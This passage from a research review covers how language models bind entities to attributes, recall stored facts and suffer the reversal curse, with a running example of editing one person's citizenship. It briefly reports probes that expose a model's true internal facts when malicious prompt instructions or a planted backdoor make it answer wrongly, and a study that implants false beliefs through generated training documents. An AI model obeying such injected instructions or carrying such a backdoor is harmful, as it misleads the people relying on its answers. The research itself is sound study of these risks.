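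In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside information that may be needed later, called the payload. The other copy, called the pointer, goes to the later token where the payload is needed. The pointer shapes the later token's query and the address shapes the earlier token's key, so the query matches the key and attention brings the payload to the later token. This is useful when a story comes before the questions about it, because the model must process the story without access to the questions.

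In each story, two characters each fill a container, for example Bob with beer and then Carla with coffee. To answer what Carla believes her cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses two lookbacks. The token "coffee" has the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". The first lookback uses pointers from the question that match this address, and fetches "second drink". This payload gives only the drink's place in the order, so the second lookback uses it as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

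The evidence comes from patching between two versions of a story. In the original, the right answer is coffee. The other version reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and the right answer is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activation from this version into the original run. When they patched at layer 56 or later, the model answered tea in all 80 pairs, so the patch carried the answer itself. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer in either version. The patch must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

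A similar mismatch appears when the story adds that one character can see the other's actions. The researchers tried to transfer this information from another run by patching either the sentence about visibility or the later tokens of the question. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places did. Patching only one place replaces either the pointer or the address, so the two no longer match. An edit to activations can therefore fail because it changes only one half of a reference.

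### Three routes to one answer

Two or three pairs are a small test of a system based on counting. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 and found that order explains only part of how models retrieve an answer. They distinguish three routes:

- The positional route uses the place of the relevant pair in the list.
- The lexical route uses the item named in the question, and looks for the pair that contains it.
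- The reflexive route uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which the model has picked up at an earlier step.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed prompts that make their answers differ. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

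| Route that controls the answer | What the patch brings with it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The pair with Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Nothing that matters | Tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran such tests on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using two tasks for all nine and all ten tasks for two of them. The positional route mostly determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but in the middle of a list of 20 pairs it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that no route predicted came from pairs close to the one the positional route indicated, as if the model represented the pair's position only approximately.

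The lexical and reflexive routes are sharper and make up for this. Which one the model uses depends on word order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the token whose vector contains that information. The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea because "tea" comes later, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model first has to find "tea" and obtain from it a pointer back to "Tim".

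If the patched model answers "pie", the patch may have carried the word itself rather than the reflexive route's pointer to it. To test this, the researchers used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", does not occur in the original prompt. At the layer in question, the patch did not make the model answer "cod", which makes sense if it contained a pointer, since the original prompt had no "cod" to point to. One layer later, when the model had already retrieved the word, the same patch did produce "cod".

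They then combined the routes in a formula for the score of each pair i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes indicate. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centered on i_P. Its width σ and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with place in the list.

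The formula's predicted probabilities for each answer had an average similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the patched model's actual probabilities, over many patches to Gemma-2-2B on one task. A version that always picks the pair at i_P scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 scored by treating all pairs as equally likely.

Changing the order code alone reliably redirects the answer when there are two pairs, but in the middle of a long list the lexical and reflexive routes may still lead to the old answer. As the researchers added more filler text between the pairs, the lexical route weakened and the positional route became less precise. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

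### A grid of entities and relations

In the examples so far, each entity had one attribute to retrieve. But a person like Lena Hart has a citizenship, a birthplace and an employer, so the model also needs to keep track of which attribute is which. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied texts in which entities have several attributes in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026). In one example, a table was manufactured in Australia, designed in Italy, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico, and a brush was designed in France and manufactured in China.

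They numbered the entities and relations by first appearance, so Italy is at (1, 2), for the first entity and second relation, and China is at (2, 1). Each relation keeps its number throughout the text, so China gets relation 1 for "manufactured in" even though the brush's design is mentioned before its manufacture. They then fitted a linear map from the activation at each country to its two numbers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a few directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Along the two most important directions, the activations formed a grid, with entities on one axis and relations on the other.

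The models also use the grid. The researchers asked a model to complete the pattern "table to Australia, brush to", where the correct answer was China. When they shifted the activation at "Australia" from relation 1 to relation 2, the model's preference moved from China towards France. When they moved an attribute's activation across the grid, the model favoured that attribute most inside its own cell and less the further it was from that cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while doing so along random directions did not.

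This is the closest finding yet to a literal table of slots, with a row for each entity and a column for each relation. The table varies somewhat between subjects. A map fitted on one kind of text, such as cities, typically accounted for 45% to 80% of the variation in the numbers on another, such as jobs. Relations with similar meanings also had similar codes, so the columns are not purely abstract. Dai and colleagues used examples to indicate which relation they were asking about, because a question that names the relation lets the model match phrases instead of using the table. Their results therefore don't show how much a model relies on the table when someone simply asks where the brush was made.

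A text can give an entity two values for one relation, one in reality and another in a picture or in someone's mind. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which colour the model reports. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a counterfactual, also controlled answers about fiction, the past and other people's beliefs, with transfer scores of 0.71 to 0.89 in three models of about three billion parameters. These models apparently use the same mechanism to keep beliefs and the contents of paintings separate from reality.

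### Updates leave the old facts in place

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a table of where objects are and overwrite its cells when the objects move. The prompts described seven boxes, then gave instructions to put in, remove or move objects. If a model kept an up-to-date table, probes should be able to recover every object's location before the model answers. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the final token located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The model seems to work out a box's contents only when the question comes, using information from across the text.

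The model processes an instruction to put an object in a box using the same order-code subspaces as for the original description. When an instruction removes an object, the model instead adds a tag that suppresses the object's name as an answer in general, without undoing the link between the object and its box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they then observed.

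Swaps also leave the original links unchanged. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) used prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then someone swaps the contents. When asked about Box R, the model switches from Box R's tag to Box S's and reads "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, using only 38 of the 672 attention heads gave an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads.

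If this holds for ordinary text, a prompt that calls Lena Hart Peruvian and later says she has become Japanese contains both bindings, and the model has to apply the update when it answers to get her nationality right. Even a correction in plain words would then add a pointer to the new value rather than overwrite the old one.

### Two entities on one token

Adding a tag to an item works because each item has its own token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied what happens when one token has to represent two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each hinting at one of 15 traits, and trained a probe on the model's activations at the full stops to predict the traits of all the characters so far. The probe could learn several sets of weights, which they call slots, and select among them.

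The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one set of weights and 47.0% with two. One of the two sets specialised in the character that the text was describing, and the other in the character described just before. Their weights correlated at only r = .11, so the slots they read are nearly orthogonal. For example, if Bob's description follows Alice's, the model represents Alice's patience in one direction at the end of her description and in a nearly unrelated direction at the end of Bob's.

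Patching and steering showed that the model uses the prior-entity slot only for some purposes. In a list where Bob comes after Alice, changing what Bob's tokens contained about Alice affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?". Adding a suitable prior-entity direction could also make the model report that two neighbours had opposite traits. But patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall or what the tall character was called, while patching Alice's own tokens changed both answers. The model therefore does not use the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens to answer factual questions about her. This fits the surgery experiments on GPT-OSS, where a word's later copies also mattered little to its identity.

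Bogdan and Lindsey therefore tested models on a pair of sentences that should be difficult for such a system: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A model has to bind "food" to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. When models had to name the object immediately, Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, often failed. A model could score 75% by storing one binding for each object and guessing the rest, so even that score wouldn't show that it had understood the sentences.

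Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's token can hold one binding. The failures therefore probably came from needing two bindings on one token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recent frontier models at the time, mostly got the original sentences right. They may have a richer code for two bindings or spread the bindings over neighbouring tokens, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. A model that can reason in writing can avoid the problem more easily by restating the sentence as separate facts.

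### Which kinds of slot a prompt creates

The shared role code has the strongest support. Tags estimated from one set of names work on others, and often in other tasks too. However, the role is usually something like "second thing mentioned", and even the grid's columns are numbered by the order in which a text introduces its relations. The model uses these tags to organise a text as it reads. But Lena Hart may be second in one prompt and fifth in the next, so the model can't keep lasting facts about her in them.

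These experiments give only partial evidence for the shared filler code that a two-hop question needs. Factorizability means that the model represents France the same way, apart from its tag, whether France belongs to the first person or the second. But France is always an attribute in these experiments, and Feng and Steinhardt's equations allow entities and attributes to have entirely different codes. None of the experiments tested whether the code for a country the model has just looked up can also start the next lookup.

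Models show little sign of keeping an entity's attributes in one shared record. A prompt's facts about Lena Hart are stored at the tokens that state them, linked by her tag and her name, and the model retrieves the ones it needs to answer a question. An edit can therefore change one attribute without changing the others, as the patching of single countries showed. For the same reason, changing her citizenship at one token does not update a sentence elsewhere about her passport.

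A model can represent a binding correctly and still give an answer that contradicts it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that detect names, countries, occupations and foods in a model's activations and use the binding subspace to pair them. They trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The researchers then used malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor planted in training, and the model's gender bias to make it answer wrongly. In all three cases, the probes recovered the facts in the text more faithfully than the model reported them. If a prompt says that Lena Hart has moved to Japan, a probe might therefore show that the model has bound her to Japan even when it answers with her old country.

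## When training produces variable binding and when it produces association

Trained language models already have ways to bind items in a prompt, so experiments on them reveal little about how those mechanisms arose. Researchers study this by training small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, where they control all of the data. A network can solve such a task by binding or by association, which means learning which answers tend to go with which inputs. Varied training data makes binding more likely, which matters for editing because a training set with one fact about Lena Hart has almost no variety.

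### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign values to variables and a last line that asks for one variable's value. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q and then asks for z, the answer is 8. The model has to follow a chain of one to four assignments to reach a digit and ignore distractor chains, some of which branch off from the correct one.

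For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. After step 14,000, accuracy rose sharply again and ended above 99.9%. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases.

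To find out what the model had learned in the last phase, Wu and colleagues patched in activations from programs with a different digit at the start of the chain. When the answer was not near the top of the program, the value moved along the chain one assignment at a time. In the example, it moved from the first line to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and then to the "z" in the question. This happened roughly between layers 6 and 10.

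The residual stream therefore works as an addressable memory, in which a variable's name is the address and attention heads fetch the value stored there. Names and digits occupy different parts of the stream. Swapping only the ten directions that best predicted the digit changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the 26 that best predicted the variable's name worked 87% of the time. No single position seems to hold a table of all the variables, since probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of the assigned values.

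One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the model represents a value similarly at each step. This is some evidence for a shared filler code. Answering a two-hop question about stored facts requires more, because the question doesn't name the intermediate entity, whereas in these programs the name that starts each lookup appears in the text.

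The model also kept its old shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, it still sends the answer straight to the end of the program in an early layer. Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because the shortcut gives the right answer. But when Wu and colleagues varied the length of the programs, accuracy dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17 if the answer was on the first line, and stayed high if it was further down. The model could follow chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not in the first two lines. The same network therefore uses binding for some inputs and an association for others.

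Whether the model learned to bind depended on the programs. In early experiments with shorter chains or fewer distractors, models learned shortcuts such as choosing the value of the longest chain. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similarly sudden change in a model that learned arithmetic with variables. The model's accuracy jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, just as its attention began to retrieve the values assigned to variables.

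### How much variety binding needs

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) systematically varied the training data. The model's task is to continue a pattern. After "dog cup dog, tree hat", the next word should be "tree", because the example has the form ABA. After "dog cup cup, tree hat", it should be "hat", because the form is ABB. The words are arbitrary tokens, redrawn for every prompt.

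In models that learned to bind, a few attention heads at the third word attend to the earlier word that it repeats, and mark the third word as an A or a B. The mark is the same whatever the words are, so it is a shared role code. To test whether a model uses it, Li and Webb averaged the third word's activation over many ABA prompts to get e_A, and over ABB prompts with the same words to get e_B. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the third word's activation z in every layer:

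z → z − e_A + e_B

The words stay the same, but a model that relies on the role should now answer "hat" instead of "tree". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the other rule's answer.

| What varied in training | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety | Did the model with little variety pass ordinary tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) | No |
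| Share of words tied to one role | Near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) | Yes |
| Size of the vocabulary | 5% (100 words) | Close to 100% (500 or more) | Yes |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (two rules) | 95% (ten rules) | Yes |

The result for the number of examples is the least informative, because the models trained on 200 examples had memorised them. The other three results are more interesting because the models answered correctly without using the role. But in the comparison of rules, the ten rules use patterns of five words and the two rules use patterns of three, so the number of rules may not explain the whole difference.

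Li and Webb measured the effects of vocabulary and rules when the models first reached 95% accuracy. With much longer training, the flip rate eventually rose sharply even in models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 words. Model size also affected the flip rate. With a 50-word vocabulary, the flip rate when accuracy converged was 0% in a model with 86 million parameters and 96% in one with half a million. Li and Webb think the small model lacks the capacity for the shortcut.

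The design of the network made little difference to the flip rate. With 10,000 words, three transformers that each lacked a feature thought to help with binding had flip rates between about 90% and 100%. A plain MLP, which has no attention, reached 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer to learn the task.

Li and Webb found a similar but weaker pattern on a second task, where a model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and should answer "tall". Swapping the binding IDs flipped the answer 100% of the time, but only 44% of the time when every word was always an entity or always an attribute. A smaller drop makes sense, because a model that knows "tall" is always an attribute still has to work out whose attribute it is.

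### Right answers without a variable

A low flip rate could also mean that the model represents roles in a way that the averaged activations don't capture. The reversed-role test avoids this problem because it uses only the model's answers.

Suppose "dog" appears only in role A during training and "cup" only in role B. The model can then tell from the third word alone which rule applies, without comparing it to the first two. An ordinary test keeps the same restriction, so it can't distinguish a model that does this from one that has learned the rule. The reversed-role test puts "cup" in role A and "dog" in role B. The rule still gives the right answer, but the association between words and roles gives the wrong one.

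With 100 words that each had a fixed role in training, models did almost perfectly on ordinary tests but failed the reversed ones. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed both, even when every word had a fixed role in training. Fixed roles therefore allow a model to rely on association, but it may still learn the rule if the vocabulary is too large for association to be easier.

Correct answers are also weak evidence about how a model stores facts in its weights. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse, in which a model cannot use a fact in reverse. The methods worked only if training sometimes required the model to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Without those predictions, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero.

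Inside the successful models, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and linear probes showed no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this to mean the model stores the two directions as separate entries. But they compared activations at the point where the model produces its answer. The two questions have different answers, so these activations could differ even if the model read both answers from one record. The dependence on what the model had to predict is better evidence for separate entries.

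### What this suggests about a single edit

Wu et al. and Li and Webb studied binding within a prompt, but variety in the training data also matters when a model learns facts it will store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when each person had one biography and 96.6% when each had five that varied in wording and sentence order. With one biography per person, the models had mostly learned to predict each detail from the details before it rather than from the person's name.

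In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on facts and controlled how many of ten kinds of context each fact appeared in. The models always learned to recall a fact perfectly in the contexts where it had appeared in training. But when each fact appeared in very few contexts, recall in other contexts could fail, and in some setups more training did not help.

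These results suggest that fine-tuning a model on Lena Hart's new citizenship should produce an association, though neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and Webb tested this. The training data contains one person, one relation, one country and perhaps a few phrasings, with Hart always the subject and Japan always the object. A link from the wording of the question to "Japan" fits this data perfectly. Once the model has learned that link, its training error is close to zero, so there is little pressure to learn anything more general. This would explain why the model gets the direct question right and the head-of-state question wrong.

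The main objection is that an edit starts from a model that can already bind variables. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on mathematics track entities with mostly the same circuit as the original model, but more effectively. An edit might likewise store its fact in a form that existing mechanisms can use. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) report that this can happen. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", models could name the language spoken in John Doe's city.

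The variety may also come from other facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with varied biographies to the training data, accuracy on people who still had only one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a similar effect in fine-tuning, where a model memorised facts in one fixed form and was then trained on some of them with ten different prompts. Its accuracy on the full set reached 0.95 with prompts it had not seen. So an edit trained with little variety need not produce an isolated association if the model has learned from other facts how to use similar ones.

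Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for why editing a fact can fail to change what the model infers from it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, they argue that fine-tuning often stores a fact in layers that multi-step reasoning doesn't read from. If so, the model may have a usable representation of the new fact, but in the wrong layers.

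Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of the inference in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false facts by training a model on 40,000 generated documents, varying how many different prompts they used to generate the documents while keeping the total fixed. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the facts in indirectly related tasks. This is what the inference predicts, but varied documents may also state more of a fact's consequences, in which case the model could learn each one as a separate association.

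A better test would keep the amount of training fixed, vary the number of people, relations and phrasings, and exclude from the training data every consequence the researchers plan to ask about. It should also include an intervention like Li and Webb's role swap. Researchers could use people whose citizenship the model learned in pretraining to estimate the average change in activation from a Japanese citizen's name to a Peruvian citizen's name. They would first check that adding this change alters the model's answers about other Japanese citizens, then add it at Lena Hart's name in the edited model. If the edit had put Japan where the model keeps other people's citizenships, the answers about her country and its head of state should both switch to Peru's. If the edit had only linked the question to "Japan", the model should still answer "Japan" when asked for her country.

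## Whether stored facts are read through one representation of the entity

Swapping countries at Lena Hart's name is a fair test of an edit only if the model normally looks up people's citizenships there. There is good evidence that models often do something like this for facts learned in pretraining. When a prompt names a well-known entity, the model builds a representation of the entity at the last token of the name, and later layers read many different attributes from that representation. However, the sharing seems to work in only one direction. A model can recall a great deal about a person when it reads their name and still be unable to give that name as an answer.

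### From a name to an attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed the account of recall that most later work starts from. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". On their account, recall has three steps:

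1. Early layers gather the name at its last token, and MLP layers there add many of the entity's attributes.
2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the entity's representation.

Blocking attention provides evidence that the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does. When the last token could not attend to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced that probability by 35% to 45%.

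To study the first step, they converted the vector at the last token of the name into the 50 words it most favoured. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, almost half of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. Cancelling the output of ten early MLP layers at that token cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%. Converting vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the difference is large.

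In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token that favoured the right answer over every other word. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's representation, so attention selected it rather than copying the top-ranked word. Some of the knowledge is in the attention heads themselves. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head already linked the entity's name to the answer.

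Part of this sharing follows from the transformer's design. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, the vector at "Music" is the same in "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded by". Whatever the model reads from the name has to pass through that vector. The vector is therefore a shared record of the entity, but it may not be the kind an editor needs. If some neurons add "citizen of Japan" to Lena Hart's vector and others add "travels on a Japanese passport", changing the first group leaves the second unchanged.

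### More than one route

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined the enrichment step more closely, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze an entity's representation at different layers to find the point after which it needed no more processing. That point was on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which supports the claim that enrichment happens early.

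They then looked for a minimal set of layers that was enough for the model to recall each fact. For example, they replaced the activations for Angela Merkel with those for Bill Gates at the layers outside the set, and checked whether the model still gave Merkel's mother tongue as German. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and different relations used different sets of layers. For more than 80% of facts, a second, deeper set was also enough, although the model may never use it in a normal run.

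The representation at the end of this process is necessary for recall but often not sufficient. When the researchers overwrote it with the other entity's, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. When they gave later layers the finished representation and earlier layers the wrong entity, Llama answered correctly for only 56% of facts and Qwen for 44%. For the rest, the models also needed earlier, unfinished versions, so a model does not always finish building an entity's representation before reading facts from it.

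The components that recall facts also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but reports that attention matters more in Qwen-type models.

Some of the information that determines the answer bypasses the entity's representation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time, using prompts that specify a year. In four open-weight models, the year affected the answer by two routes. One adjusts the entity's representation to fit the year. The other goes straight from the year to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers use it to favor the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the effects added up. If Lena Hart changes citizenship, her old country is still the right answer for 2015, so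 an edit would have to change what the model retrieves about her for today and leave the earlier answer alone. An edit made only at her name might miss the direct route.

### Many names for one entity

A single record is useful only if the model reaches it however the input refers to the entity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a well-known example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a feature, meaning a direction in the model's activations, that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, to mentions of it in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature reaches its strongest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

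Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested how widely this holds, using about 7,800 entities and five models. They took the vector at the last token of each mention and measured how well the vectors for one entity cluster together and separate from those for other entities. Each model read the sentence twice, and they took the vector from the second reading so that it could reflect words after the name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that can refer to several things and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities that go by several names.

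In Llama-2-7B, the representations of the country of Georgia and the US state of Georgia overlap in the earliest layers and are clearly separate by layer 8. The clusters are sharpest about a fifth of the way through the network, and 20 dimensions are enough to show them. The researchers chose those dimensions using the entities' labels, so the clusters, like a successful probe, show that the model represents identity, but not that it uses this representation to recall facts.

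In a smaller experiment, Sakata and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B gives the same answer when an organisation is called by different names. They asked when organisations were founded and where their headquarters are. The most common answer made up 71% of responses on average for 20 organisations whose various names look alike, and 39% for 20 whose names look very different. Some of the gap could be because the less familiar names are rare in training. Either way, someone who edits a fact under one name can't assume that the model will use it under another.

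### Entity cells

The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found are the most direct evidence for a single point of access. An entity cell is an MLP neuron that responds to one entity regardless of what the prompt asks about it. To find such neurons, the researchers took 200 popular entities and put them in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured each neuron's activation a at the last token of the name, and compared it with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 unrelated prompts:

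z = (a − μ) / σ

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a neuron's stability score for an entity is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about that entity. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and by about the same amount each time. The highest-scoring neuron is the entity's candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28 layers.

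The first test was to suppress a cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3 on the Obama cell, the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 (normal recall) to 0.123, while its recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed, meaning that suppressing the cell impaired recall about its own entity without disrupting the model more generally.

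The second test activated a cell when the prompt contained no name. The researchers replaced the name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average representation of many entities. They then set the Obama cell to a value typical of prompts about Obama, or to an exaggerated version of that value. On questions the model could answer when given the name, a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% with the average representation alone or with another entity's cell. Activating a single neuron nearly always worked as well as activating five.

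The cells also seem to track the entity rather than its spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell. The acronym and full name of the FBI also shared a top cell, as did the name of Paris in several scripts.

One neuron probably couldn't restore so many answers unless the model normally retrieves those facts through a common representation. I think the neuron works more like a key that lets later layers retrieve the facts than like a record of them, because its activation is a single number, which cannot contain Obama's spouse, party and birthplace. Changing the key changes access to everything about Obama, so it is the wrong place to correct one fact.

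Both interventions also go beyond what happens in a normal run. Multiplying an activation by −3 makes the neuron push the residual stream in the opposite direction, which does more than remove its contribution. In the second test, the researchers tuned the strength separately for each entity, with options up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. The results show that these neurons can control recall, but probably overstate how much recall depends on any one neuron.

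The list of cells contains some signs that spelling matters too. Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same top cell, which is reasonable for two closely related states. But Troy shares its top cell with Helen of Troy, and Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Each pair of names ends in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at the last token. A shared ending doesn't always have this effect, since Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. Yona and colleagues also used two prompts per entity, which makes it easier for a neuron to look stable by chance than if they had used more.

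The pattern is much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3-8B gave less consistent results, and models from other developers did worse still. Within Qwen2.5, fine-tuning the 7B model to follow instructions left the top cell unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | How many of these also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
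| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

These models may have entity records that they reach through groups of neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. Hochman and colleagues also found few signs of a distinct identity step in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted an entity's vector into an unrelated prompt to see if the model would write out the entity's full name. This worked for at least one layer on the main path in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, even though the models recalled the facts correctly. The vector may still identify the entity in a form this method can't detect.

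### The reversal curse

All of this concerns prompts that name the entity. Models have difficulty with the opposite kind of question, which describes the entity and asks for its name, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made widely known in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name and description always in the same order. The model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders did not help.

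GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance in facts it had already learned. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The problem didn't arise when the fact was in the prompt. This fits the experiments on in-context binding, where a model can retrieve either item from the text.

One explanation is the way models are trained. Next-token prediction trains a model to produce later text from earlier text, never the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation with GLM, a family of models that can also be trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. After next-token training on facts with the name first, two GLM models scored 0% when they had to produce the name. After fill-in-the-blank training on the same facts, they scored 88% and 74%.

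*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation. In its simplified model, one block of a weight matrix stores the links from first items to second items, and another block stores the links back. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training only on forward facts leaves the second block at zero, so the model has no preference for the right answer to a reversed question. This is the separate-associations design, with one stored link for each direction.

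Most of the remedies add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order, and greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. The paper argues that the models already understood inverse relations and failed only because of word order. But a model that needs to see both orders may be storing the fact twice, as the experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest.

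### Reading an entity and producing one

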